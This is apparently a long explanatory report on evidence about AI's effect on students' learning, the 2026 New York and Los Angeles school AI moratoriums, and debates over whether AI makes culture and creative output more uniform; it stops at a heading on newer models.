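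They argue that only AI use can explain why results got worse under supervision and better without it. However, the same pattern could appear if students had become worse readers, which would hurt them on word problems more than on graphs, and had separately used AI to cheat in unsupervised tests. K-12 Dive reports that American 15-year-olds' reading scores on an international test fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, while their mathematics scores did not change significantly. AI may be one reason for the weaker reading.

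Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth interned there. It isn't obvious which result would have suited the company, since this one implies that students often don't do ALEKS exercises themselves.

### International test scores

The international test is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It measures 15-year-olds' reading, mathematics and science. In 2025, 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part (OECD, 2026), and PISA asked them for the first time how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork. On average across OECD countries, only 14% said never or almost never, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

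Students who did not use AI for specific tasks, such as summarising a text or drafting an essay, scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did, which the OECD equates to about a year of schooling. Family income does not explain the gap, because non-users tended to come from poorer families. But students who struggle with an essay have more reason to ask a chatbot to draft it, so low ability may lead to AI use as well as result from it. The OECD warns against reading the gap as an effect of AI.

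Results for students who used AI more generally, "to help me learn", were more mixed. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that weekly users did better than everyone else, including non-users. Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, reports that weekly users did about as well as non-users. The lead in the first report is probably because weekly users come from richer families, since the OECD finds that they score level with non-users after adjusting for family background. Daily and occasional users did slightly worse than both weekly users and non-users.

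Daily AI users who often had to judge the quality of AI-generated information in lessons scored 13 points higher in science than other daily users, according to The Star. The lessons may not explain the gap, because richer students get more of them. Among all students, the OECD finds no link between such lessons and science scores once it accounts for students' and schools' backgrounds.

Across OECD countries, PISA reading scores fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and mathematics scores fell by 22. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning. The decline began long before chatbots, as results in some countries had been stagnating or falling for well over a decade. The OECD also reports that between 2018 and 2025 reading fell most among students from wealthy families, who also use AI more. This is consistent with an effect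 of AI, but these students may differ in other ways, such as how much they use their phones.

The PISA results differ from the Chinese ones by subject. In the Chinese county, AI users lost least in Chinese and much more in science and mathematics. In PISA, reading scores fell most over the decade, while average science scores in OECD countries were stable between 2022 and 2025, when students took up AI.

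The Chinese losses also look too large to be typical. The entrance exams, like PISA, test several years of learning, and the average loss of 7% in them is roughly 0.2 SD within a single subject. A standard deviation in PISA is close to 100 points, so if half of all students in OECD countries had lost 0.2 SD in science, the average score would have fallen by about 10 points, or half a year of learning. Recovery from the pandemic might have hidden such a fall. If it didn't, either AI has harmed students in OECD countries less than those in the Chinese county, or PISA is poor at detecting the harm because it doesn't count towards anyone's marks and tests reasoning more than recent lessons.

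## What surveys and reviews say, and the school bans of 2026

School officials have had to set rules on AI without years of exam records to guide them. They have relied partly on what students and parents say and partly on reviews of existing studies, both of which are easy to misread. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States barred nearly all their students from using generative AI at school.

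### Liking AI and learning from it

Excitement about AI among Gen Z (people born from the late 1990s to about 2012) fell by 14% between 2025 and 2026, according to a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation reported in *AI is in nearly every classroom*. Nearly half of the employed respondents thought the risks of AI at work outweighed its benefits.

These answers are weak evidence about learning, because a student can dread what AI will do to her career and still learn a lot of chemistry from it. A poll that asked directly whether AI helps people learn would also be weak evidence, because people can't know how much they would have learned without it.

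Trials can improve on surveys by asking students for their opinion and then testing them. In a trial by Kreijkes and colleagues, English pupils preferred the chatbot to taking notes but learned least with it. Walker and colleagues list four trials from 2026 (Taneja et al., Henze et al., Gardella et al. and Zhao et al.) in which students also liked AI more than their results justified.

| Trial | Comparison | What students reported | What the tests showed |
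|---|---|---|---|
| Kreijkes and colleagues, 344 pupils aged 14–15 | GPT-3.5 chatbot or note-taking | They preferred the chatbot and found it more helpful | The chatbot alone gave the worst results |
| Taneja and colleagues, 124 people with a biology major | Two chatbots or a searchable textbook | The chatbots were easier and more engaging | Neither chatbot beat the textbook, and the text-only one did worst |
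| Henze and colleagues, 50 student teachers | GPT-4o chatbot or Excel, for physics data | The chatbot was more enjoyable and more effective | No significant difference |
| Gardella and colleagues, 22 programmers | GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, or a human partner | Copilot made the work lighter | Scores fell more after Copilot when people worked alone a week later |
| Zhao and colleagues, 197 college students | Feedback from GPT-5 or from a teacher | The AI's feedback was clearer and more motivating | Equal gains |

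Only the English trial clearly shows students preferring the method that taught them less. In most of the trials in the table, students felt they had benefited but their test results did not show it, and two of the trials were very small.

Ferman and colleagues (2021) tested essay feedback on about 19,000 Brazilian pupils, using software that predates ChatGPT. Pupils thought the feedback was better when human graders contributed to it, but the graders did not raise their scores any further. Cao and colleagues' students likewise felt more encouraged by the hints that taught them less. By contrast, Heldreth and colleagues (2026) found that 58 American high school students liked an interactive AI textbook more than an ordinary digital one and remembered more of it several days later. These trials suggest that whether students like an AI tool is a poor guide to whether they learn from it.

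Students have a good reason to be pleased with AI even when they learn less, because it saves them time. In Barcaui's trial in Brazil, students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT took 3.2 hours, against 5.8 hours for the others, but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Students asked how AI affects their learning will probably think of how it affected their last assignment.

### Fifty-two studies out of 1,686

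The reviews from SCALE, a research centre at Stanford, are the most careful attempts to sort the research relevant to schools. Fesler and colleagues searched a collection of 818 papers in October 2025 and found 20 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. By the end of June 2026 the collection had grown to 1,686 papers, and Walker and colleagues found 32 more:

| Step in the November review | Papers |
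|---|---|
| Added to the collection since the March review | 868 |
| Used a randomised trial or a comparison designed to imitate one | 201 |
| Went to human reviewers | 97 |
| Met the standard | 32 |
| Total with the 20 from March | 52 |

Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash first screened 185 of the 201 papers, scoring each from 1 to 3 on eight questions, such as whether the groups were alike at the start. Human reviewers did not see the 104 papers that scored 1 on any question. The 16 papers that Gemini did not screen arrived late and went straight to the researchers. The standards came from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's guide to judging education research.

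Most of the 1,686 papers on AI in education never tried to measure an effect, so it is somewhat unfair to quote "52 out of 1,686" as a sign that the research is poor, as commentators often do. In the March collection, 46% of papers were descriptive, such as surveys of how teachers use AI, and 46% were technical. Of the 201 papers that tried to measure cause and effect, 32, or about one in six, did it well enough, which is a fairer measure.

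The conclusions changed considerably between the two reviews. In March, Fesler and colleagues thought tools with teaching guardrails showed more promise than ordinary chatbots. By November, Walker and colleagues had trials with conflicting results and could not say which features of a tool matter. In March, the evidence on teachers' use of AI looked encouraging, because AI saved them time without making their lesson plans worse. The November review added the Turkish trial in which students' motivation fell after their teachers got an AI tool. The March review included only trials in which ordinary chatbots harmed students' later unaided work or made no difference to it. The November review added two in which American college students learned more with ordinary chatbots.

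Nine months of new papers weakened three of the main findings, so the November conclusions may not last long either. The finding that held up best is that students seem to learn more when AI explains things than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently.

The March review had no strong study of students using AI in American schools, and the November one has five. They disagree:

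- The NUMI trial in Tennessee found no overall gain from an AI tutor.
- Rismanchian and colleagues' records from the ALEKS mathematics program suggest that students practised less and remembered less after ChatGPT's release.
- Heldreth and colleagues found a gain from the AI textbook, among only 58 students.
- Two studies by Schechter and colleagues (2025) found that sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing program, scored about 8 points higher on one state's English test and 10.5 points higher on another's.

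The Coursemojo studies covered 25 schools and nearly 5,000 pupils and used ordinary state tests, so they are more relevant to schools than most of the trials. But pupils were not assigned at random, and in the second study pupils did no better on a separate commercial test.

Walker and colleagues admit several weaknesses. Most papers in the collection are preprints, which have not been peer-reviewed, and the search may miss studies that appeared only in journals. The AI screening may have thrown out good studies. Most of the new trials took place in colleges, and none shows whether gains last. The list also leaves out Strömberg and colleagues' study of Chinese students, perhaps because it appeared too late.

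There are two further reasons for caution. Three of the 52 papers date from 2018 or 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and tested older kinds of software. Ten of the 28 new studies of students had fewer than 100 participants.

### Why averages can look so good

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. Some meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education have reported average gains several times larger than those in the better trials. There are three reasons to distrust such averages.

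Many studies test students while they still have the AI. The same trial can count as a success or a failure, depending on which result goes into the average. In the Turkish mathematics trial, GPT Base raised practice marks and lowered exam marks. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave American university students AI feedback on their mathematical proofs for a semester, which improved their homework but not their exam results. Pooling the practice and homework marks from these two trials would show a large gain from AI, while pooling the exam marks would show a loss or no effect.

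Many studies also lack a fair comparison, for instance because the class with ChatGPT had a different teacher or more time. A meta-analysis can't fix this by adding more studies. An average of all 201 papers that Walker and colleagues started with would have included 169 that did not meet the review's standard.

The last problem is that the trials are small. The typical trial in the meta-analysis that Chung and colleagues cite has two groups of 36 students, so a gain must reach about 0.47 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published trials will show gains of around half a standard deviation or more even if the true gain is 0.1, and averaging them will not correct the overestimate.

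The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* was more cautious. According to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, it found that students often do better work with AI, but that the gains often disappear, and sometimes turn into losses, when they lose access. This closely matches the March review, but it is weak confirmation because there were so few good trials that the OECD probably relied on many of the same ones.

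### What New York and Los Angeles did

Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor wanted to embrace ChatGPT, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules.

New York's new policy is a one-year moratorium, for the 2026–27 school year, on any software that lets students work with generative AI at school. It covers children from the city's classes for two-year-olds up to 8th grade, when most are 13 or 14. That is nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's public school students, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city makes exceptions for students with disabilities who need assistive technology,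 such as software that lets them type with their eyes, and for students still learning English.

High school students get two 45-minute lessons a year about AI, and companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, are off limits to them too. Students on career courses such as computer science can use AI under supervision. Up to 50,000 others, about one in six high school students, can use one of five approved programs:

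| Program | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and using evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Step-by-step coaching in mathematics | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice on texts or videos the teacher picks | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Assignments that include checking AI output for bias | Two assignments per marking period |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One lesson a week |

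The city is also switching off the AI in more than 38 products that schools were using, and it will drop any product whose AI it can't switch off. Mayor Zohran Mamdani stressed that none of the five approved programs is a chatbot, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2026). Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, but not to mark work.

Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI for students of every age. The block affects about 378,000 students, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Filtering software stops district laptops and tablets from opening any site or app it classes as an AI tool. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on responsible use. The announcement surprised members of the school board. K-12 Dive reports that the block will stay while a committee reviews the matter, and that the committee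 will recommend a policy to the board by the end of the school year.

Campaigners want longer bans. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). The children's advocacy group Fairplay praised the Los Angeles policy in *Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026) and repeated its call for a five-year ban in all American schools.

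AI remained in Los Angeles schools after the district blocked chatbots, because Google puts AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of its search results. The district turned these off only in mid-November, after parents complained to the committee, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026). Google has said it can't separate AI from its search products for schools, and some districts are considering dropping Google altogether. This would be a large change, since American students use Google's Chromebooks more than any other laptop.

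Observers from Instruction Partners, an education non-profit, visited 32 classrooms in seven states and saw students search for a homework-style question and paste in the AI Overview, usually without reading it. *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most* (Schwartz, 2026) cites this as a reason to keep AI Overviews and general-purpose chatbots away from all schoolchildren. Schwartz, who studies students' use of AI at RAND, gave the same advice to the Los Angeles board's committee. She is more hopeful about AI tutors that don't hand over answers.

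### The case for a ban

As far as anyone can tell, students lose little when schools ban AI in lessons. In the NUMI and Khanmigo trials, the AI seemed to add little to what pupils gained from the exercises. New York's policy keeps the exercises where possible and switches off only the AI, so on this evidence its pupils should lose very little.

A school that waits a year gives up a small possible benefit and may avoid serious harm. In the Turkish trial, one of the better ones, a chatbot that gives answers lowered exam marks. There is almost no good evidence on younger children, who still have the most basic skills to learn, and none on the effects of several years of AI use at any age.

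Mamdani defended the age limit by saying he had not seen a study showing benefits in elementary or middle school, except ones sponsored by AI companies. This is close to right but slightly too strong. Google ran the Sierra Leone trial, which covered grades 7 and 8. The Coursemojo studies found gains in grade 6, though without random assignment. The New York policy excludes programs like Coursemojo along with ChatGPT, so it goes further than the evidence of harm, which concerns tools that do the work for the student.

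Another argument for the bans is practical, since a district has to check what each product does with children's data before using it, and there are hundreds of AI products that change every month. Illingworth (2026) opposes the bans in *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI* but concedes this point. He also accepts that a ban treats every child alike, whereas careful case-by-case rules work best for children with confident teachers and parents. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor interviewed by Education Week (2026), hopes a moratorium will give people time to work out how to build safe products for schools, but she would rather schools or communities made the decision than a whole district.

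### The case against a ban

The main weakness of both bans is that they barely affect AI use at home, where students do most of their outsourcing. The most worrying evidence, from the Chinese study, concerns homework. Dale reports that Los Angeles can't stop students using AI for schoolwork on their own devices unless they sign in with their district account. When a reporter asked about cheating at home, New York's chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said the city would help teachers deal with it and the policy would get parents talking.

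The bans may therefore remove the safer uses of AI and leave the riskier ones. In a lesson, a teacher can see what a student is asking and choose a tool that withholds answers. Illingworth makes this argument and adds that it matters most for children who have a phone but no adult at home who understands AI. He cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 31% of Black and Hispanic teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22% of white teenagers. But the survey did not show where they used it or whether anyone helped them, so it is weak evidence that a school ban would hurt Black and Hispanic teenagers more.

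He also cites American research on phone bans, including a study using GPS data and lockable phone pouches, which found that students used their phones much less but their test scores hardly changed on average. That should lower expectations for the AI bans, but the comparison isn't close, because a phone mostly distracts a student from the work, while a chatbot can do the work for her. His other comparison, with American programmes promoting sexual abstinence, is weaker. A large trial found that these programmes had no effect on whether teenagers had sex, but they relied on persuasion, whereas a web filter doesn't depend on students' agreement.

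A long ban could also leave students less able to use AI well. In a trial with 179 American undergraduates, Anand and Idan (2026) found that those who were better at prompting a chatbot and checking its answers learned more from it. New York's two lessons a year are unlikely to teach these skills, and Los Angeles has blocked the tools students would practise on. It is less clear that a ten-year-old needs to start learning them now.

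The exemption for teachers fits the evidence badly, because the teachers in Sungu and colleagues' trial mostly used their AI tool to prepare lessons, which New York's teachers can still do. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* takes its title from the difference between the rules for students and for teachers. ChatGPT saved teachers in England 25 minutes a week on lesson planning, which is a reason to exempt them, but the case for letting older students use a good AI tutor is at least as strong.

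On balance, the evidence supports keeping general-purpose chatbots and AI search answers out of lessons, but gives little reason to ban AI tutors that make students do the work, at least in high school. Banning either in schools is unlikely to change exam results much while students can do their homework with AI.

New York may not find out whether its policy worked. The city has promised to monitor the five programs, and a group of parents, teachers and experts will publish recommendations for later years. But it has not announced a control group. The time limits also make a clear result unlikely, since a class that uses Quill for 15 minutes a week would spend about 9 hours on it in a 36-week school year.

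Schwartz wants AI companies to build controls that stop their chatbots doing schoolwork for children, but she has not yet seen a "teen" or "tutor" mode that fully works. Such controls would be hard to enforce, because a 14-year-old can ask for an essay in the same words as an adult. It would be simpler for schools to base fewer marks on homework and more on work that students do in front of a teacher. Students could still outsource their homework, but they would lose marks later if they had learned nothing from it.

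## The argument that culture is going stale, and AI's part in it

People complained that culture had gone stale, with new work too much like old work, long before generative AI was widely used. In *Retromania* (2011), the music critic Simon Reynolds argued that pop had become obsessed with its own past, citing reunion tours, reissues and revivals. In *Ghosts of My Life* (2014), Mark Fisher imagined sending a current record back to 1995 and playing it on the radio. He thought it would surprise hardly anyone, whereas a jungle record from 1993 would have astonished a listener in 1989.

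### Sequels, ageing stars and shrinking profits

Schrecker repeated the complaint that culture is going stale in *Why is pop culture dying?* in December 2026. The five highest-grossing films of 2025 all came from existing franchises, and by her account the last film to top a year's box office without a pre-existing source was *Avatar* in 2009. The bestselling novel of 2025 belonged to the *Hunger Games* series, which began in 2008. Taylor Swift, whose first album came out in 2006, has filled the top ten of the Billboard singles chart with each of her last three albums.

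Schrecker argues that culture is going stale because the internet has made entertainment almost free, so people pay less for films, albums and books. As profits shrink, studios, labels and publishers put their remaining capital into safe bets. Audiences then tire of sequels and look for something fresh in older music, books and television.

Falling revenue hits new work hardest, as an invented example shows. A publisher can spend $100,000 on either a sequel that reliably earns $150,000 or a debut novel. One debut in ten earns $1.2 million and the rest earn nothing, so debuts earn $120,000 on average. Debuts therefore become unprofitable after a smaller fall in revenue than sequels do.

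| Average profit per book | Sequel | Debut |
|---|---|---|
| At first | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| After all revenue falls by 20% | $20,000 | −$4,000 |

At first the publisher should do both. After the fall it should publish only sequels, even though readers like debuts as much as ever.

Schrecker's main case, young adult fiction, fits this account less well. By 2013, after *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, every major publisher had opened a teen imprint, and at the peak 28 new young adult books came out every day. In the 2020s, three large publishers closed teen imprints within fifteen months. So publishers took risks on thousands of new books for a decade, then pulled back when few became hits.

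### What the data support

Most of the evidence for stagnation comes from the top of the charts, which is a poor guide to variety elsewhere because a top ten has only ten places however many songs people release. Appelo, in *Calm Down, Doomers. There Is No Sign of Cultural Decline*, accepts that a few superstars now get a huge share of attention, but points to millions of niche creators at the other end. He thinks the middle is disappearing, including mid-budget films and national pop stars.

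Changes in measurement also exaggerate the trend. Swift can fill a top ten because the chart now counts streams of every album track, whereas in 1985 only songs sold as singles could enter it. The claim that old music outsells new has a similar problem. The music industry usually counts a song as old after 18 months, so "old" includes fairly recent hits. Streaming services also count every play, while sales figures from 1995 did not count plays of a record bought in 1975.

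The run of franchise films is better evidence, because it has lasted for over a decade and doesn't depend on a change in counting method. But it shows only where stories come from, and a work can be new in other ways, as Shakespeare's plays were even though he borrowed most of his plots.

Whether a whole field appears to be going stale can depend on what researchers measure. In *Cultural evolution of beauty standards*, Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 793,199 records from 25 years of advertising, magazine covers, runway shows and editorials. The fashion models became more diverse, but their median physique stayed the same.

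The data therefore support a narrower claim than "culture is stuck". The biggest hits increasingly come from established names, but it's much less clear that the rest of culture has become more repetitive.

Generative AI can't have started this trend. Large films take years to make, so studios must have chosen many of the hits of 2025 before they could ask a chatbot for ideas. AI might still speed the trend up, but the earlier decline makes its effect harder to measure. If a variety score was already falling by 2 points a year, a fall of 6 points in the three years after ChatGPT's release would not be evidence that AI had sped up the decline.

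### How AI could add to it

The fullest account of how AI could make culture more uniform is *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025). Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, reports that *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published it as an opinion paper in March 2026. Its argument runs from how companies build language models to how people use them.

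**Models favour probable text.** Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of writing. A model that predicted perfectly, and chose each continuation as often as people do, would produce text as varied as its training data. Sourati and colleagues' argument that this training favours common continuations and smooths over unusual ones is therefore not quite right, because the narrowing depends on how the software then picks from the model's predictions.

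One setting, called temperature, controls this. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each option as often as the model predicts it. At 0.5, it squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model has learned who commits the murder in detective stories:

| Murderer | At temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A relative | 60% | 78% |
| A colleague | 30% | 20% |
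| A stranger | 10% | 2% |

Strangers go from committing one murder in ten to one in fifty. Real models choose one word at a time, so small shifts can add up over a story. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) lists low temperature among the causes of sameness. Sourati and colleagues cite research that found raising the temperature was not enough to bring back the lost variety, which suggests that low temperature is not the only cause.

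**Training on human approval narrows them further.** After the first stage, developers ask people to rate the model's answers and train it to produce the kind they rate highly. Suppose five people score two endings to a story out of 10. All five give the safe ending 7. Two give the strange ending 10 and three give it 3, an average of 5.8. Training then pushes the model towards the safe ending, although two of the five readers preferred the strange one. Developers have good reason to do this, since it makes models more helpful and coherent. Sourati and colleagues also mention newer training methods meant to keep more variety without lowering quality, so this cause may be the easiest to fix.

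**Many people use the same few models.** Writers have always borrowed ideas, but from different friends, editors and books. If a million people ask one model for a plot, they all borrow from the same source. According to Sourati and colleagues, the training data over-represent English speakers, richer countries and better-off people, so the world's writing would drift towards a particular culture's habits. People who avoid AI might drift too. Sourati told Grimmett that if everyone around him expressed themselves in a certain way, he would feel pressure to match them.

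**Users accept a suggestion that is good enough.** This would matter little if writers treated the model's first answer as a rough idea to improve on. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to choose among the model's suggestions instead of writing their own instructions. Ghafouri adds that people mistake fluent prose for reliable prose, and that the first answer they see limits what they look for next. Students who paste in a chatbot's answer are also accepting a suggestion that seems good enough.

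People read AI-assisted writing and pick up its habits, and developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. If that text is less varied than human writing, the new models learn from a narrower range of writing. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that language models could preserve today's norms and biases in this way, though it treats their effect on cultural diversity as an open question.

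Only this feedback bears directly on staleness. A model learns from what people have already written, so it tends to produce what used to be common, and people who rely on it may keep repeating older patterns. The other causes could make works resemble each other without resembling anything older. For example, the chatbot style that now irritates many readers is recent.

All five causes are plausible, and there is separate evidence for each, but nobody knows how large their combined effect is. Sourati and colleagues say that long-term studies of people who rely on AI for writing and thinking are lacking. Some of the evidence they use is also weak, such as Kosmyna and colleagues' brain recordings.

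Elgammal, a computer scientist at Rutgers University who studies creative AI, is more certain. *‘Visual elevator music’* (Elgammal, 2026) describes an experiment in which an image generator and a captioning system passed their work back and forth until the pictures became generic. The system had not trained on its own output, and he concludes that retraining would make sameness worse but isn't its source. This suggests that cleaner training data would not solve the problem.

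But Elgammal ends by declaring that cultural stagnation is "already happening". The experiment can't show that, because it didn't include people and because, as he says, any repeated translation between words and pictures loses detail, whoever does it.

### Could sameness lead to something new?

Ghafouri accepts most of the case above but expects AI to increase novelty eventually. He predicts a U-shaped curve, in which variety falls as people adopt AI and new combinations of ideas appear later. He argues that when specialists in different fields express their ideas in the same plain form, outsiders can understand and combine them more easily. In one of his examples, an architect in Seoul can borrow a support system from a Berlin design because AI tools have given both buildings the same underlying style. He cites printing as a precedent, arguing that it fixed texts in standard forms and so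 helped make the Scientific Revolution possible.

The recovery depends on people choosing and combining what AI produces. If they accept it passively, Ghafouri expects variety to fall and stay low. Too much sameness would also prevent a recovery, because people would have too little left to combine.

Some of Ghafouri's examples don't need AI. He imagines a screenwriter who puts science-fiction characters into the plot of a Western, but screenwriters did this for decades without language models. He says his theory would be wrong if novelty fell and never recovered, or if it rose immediately with no dip. The second outcome is easy to check, but the first isn't, because he doesn't say how long the dip should last. It could be long, since more than a century passed between Gutenberg's press and Galileo's telescope. Ten years of falling variety would therefore fit both permanent decline and the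 U-shape.

Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture* quotes a science-fiction passage by Gene Wolfe that offers a more appealing argument for recombination. A character whose people can speak only in officially approved clichés still manages to tell a story with them, and the narrator learns several things from it. People can do a lot with standard parts if they have something of their own to say.

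### Why AI might add variety instead

The most direct reply to the pessimists is that cheaper production lets more people try unusual things. In the publishing example, if AI cuts the cost of a book from $100,000 to $75,000, the average debut, which earns $96,000, becomes profitable again and the publisher can afford to take risks. Someone writing alone may not need a publisher. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (2025) expects lively subcultures to form around AI art and some of their members to make a good living from it.

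If Schrecker is right about the cause of stagnation, this reply deserves to be taken seriously, because AI would make risks cheaper to take. But AI could also worsen stagnation, because abundant, nearly free AI entertainment would reduce what people pay for other entertainment, and a further 22% fall in revenue would make debuts unprofitable again.

Appelo makes a broader version of the argument without relying on AI. He says that in mature markets the basic form of a product is fixed, but the details can vary endlessly. Dutch supermarkets that once sold a few kinds of peanut butter now sell it with chilli, lemongrass or garlic. American television series of the 1980s shared one length and one structure, while streaming services now vary both. The television example is the better one. The peanut butter comes from a handful of brands, and suggests how a market can offer great choice with little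 that is really new. His evidence consists entirely of examples, as does most of the evidence on the other side.

Competition could also limit sameness. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) uses game theory, the mathematics of how people act when their rewards depend on what others do, to argue that competition promotes diversity in markets that reward novelty. For example, suppose a chatbot suggests a heist plot to ten writers. Heists attract 1,000 readers in total, ghost stories attract 300, and writers who choose the same kind of story share its readers equally. If all ten write heists, each gets 100 readers, but a writer who switches to a ghost story gets 300.

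| Writers choosing heists | Writers choosing ghosts | Readers per heist writer | Readers per ghost writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 111 | 300 |
| 8 | 2 | 125 | 150 |
| 7 | 3 | 143 | 100 |

When everyone writes heists, the first writer to switch to ghost stories triples her readership. A second follows, and then the switching stops because a third would have only 100 readers. The chatbot gave everyone the same advice, but the market still ends up with both kinds of story.

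This works only if readers notice and reward the difference. An unusual work email doesn't gain its writer more readers, and a student's essay has only one reader. Schrecker would add that studios no longer find novelty profitable, but she also describes people searching old catalogues for something fresh, which suggests that there is still demand for it.

People also like to be distinctive, and many already avoid sounding like a chatbot. Wang (2026) reports in *A New Kind Of Creative Poverty* that almost every writer she knows is repelled by telltale words such as "delve" and "tapestry", and that readers have become obsessed with running text through AI detectors. People won't all adopt a style that embarrasses them. However, a writer who deletes "delve" may keep the chatbot's outline and argument, which readers are much less likely to notice. The writers and keen readers Wang describes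 may also be more sensitive to style than most people.

The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi argues that cultures both lose and generate variety. Globalisation is a good test, because people long expected it to make the world uniform. Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* describes a study that found cultural values diverged worldwide over 40 years but grew more similar within regions. Springer Nature Communities' *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* presents evidence that cultures are diverging even as people drink the same coffee and watch the same shows.

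This is a good reason to doubt predictions of total uniformity. It is weaker evidence about stories and songs, since the first of these studies measured values, and Scimex notes that many other forms of culture did become more alike. Diversity also depends on the balance between loss and creation. A culture with 100 styles that loses five a year and invents five stays at 100. If AI cut the inventions to three, the culture would be down to 80 after ten years, even though new styles appeared every year. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which Acerbi co-wrote, argues that intelligent machines are changing how culture varies, how it spreads and what survives, all at once. The past balance between loss and creation may therefore not hold.

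### The fear that greets every new medium

Defenders of AI often point out that critics also feared for culture when earlier technologies arrived. Photography didn't kill painting and film didn't kill theatre, as Elgammal accepts. Listeners once accused hip hop producers of lacking talent and stealing from older music, but the genre went on to transform pop. This record is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a new tool is ruining culture, since people have felt the same about tools that turned out to be good for it.

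Painting survived photography, but that doesn't prove that AI is harmless. Some of the old fears were partly right. Photography largely destroyed the trade in painted miniature portraits, and Sourati and colleagues blame global communication technology for some of the gradual loss of variety in language and thought. Survival is also a weak test, because culture could survive AI and still be less varied than it would have been, which is all that the homogenisation claim requires.

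Elgammal answers that AI differs in kind because no earlier technology summarised, regenerated and ranked news, songs, pictures and papers millions of times a day using the same built-in standard of what is typical. He has a point, though search engines and social media feeds were ranking culture on a vast scale before chatbots existed.

The synthesiser is probably the most instructive precedent. Many hits of the mid-1980s share the same electric piano sound because musicians used a Yamaha DX7 preset unchanged. Pop became more alike in that respect, until musicians got bored and moved on. But the DX7 supplied only the sound, and people still had to write the tune and the words, whereas a chatbot or music generator can supply all three.

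## How varied AI systems' own output is

The simplest way to test whether AI produces uniform work is to study its output without human users involved. Researchers give AI systems a creative task and measure how similar the answers are, ideally using people's answers to the same task as a baseline. In most of these tests, individual AI answers compare well with people's, but they are much more alike as a group.

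### Original answers that resemble each other

In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave 22 language models and 102 people three standard tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the first, test-takers list creative uses for an everyday object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start with a given word and write the next word that comes to mind, then the next, up to 20 times. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. PNAS Nexus published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, but all the models date from 2024.

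The main comparison used seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, so that a shared maker could not explain any resemblance:

| Test | Originality, AI | Originality, people | Similarity, AI | Similarity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Forward Flow | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

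Software scored originality by how distant in meaning a suggested use was from the object or, in the two word tests, how distant the words were from each other. The models scored slightly higher than people on two tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. On all three, the models' answers were much more alike than people's.

Both results can be true because an answer's originality score doesn't depend on what others answered. Suppose ten models and ten people each give a use for a fork. All ten models give "wind chime", which scores well because it has little to do with eating. The people's answers include "eating cake", "raking a flowerpot" and "combing a doll's hair". "Eating cake" lowers their average score, but their ten answers have almost nothing in common. A test that rewarded rare answers would have given "wind chime" a low score.

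Models also tend to phrase things similarly, which could make their ideas look more alike than they are. To check this, Wenger and Kenett repeated the uses test with one-word answers only. The models' answers were still about twice as similar to each other as people's were (0.29 against 0.15). Switching to another company's chatbot would add little variety, because the seven companies' models were almost as similar to each other as five versions of Llama were.

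Researchers disagree about how creative the average model is. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, found that models beat the average person in most published comparisons, while *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential* found them no better than the average person on the ten-word test. Both found that the most creative people still beat the models. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports that larger models score higher, but that the gains shrink as models grow. None of these scores measures how varied a set of outputs is.

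### Newer models

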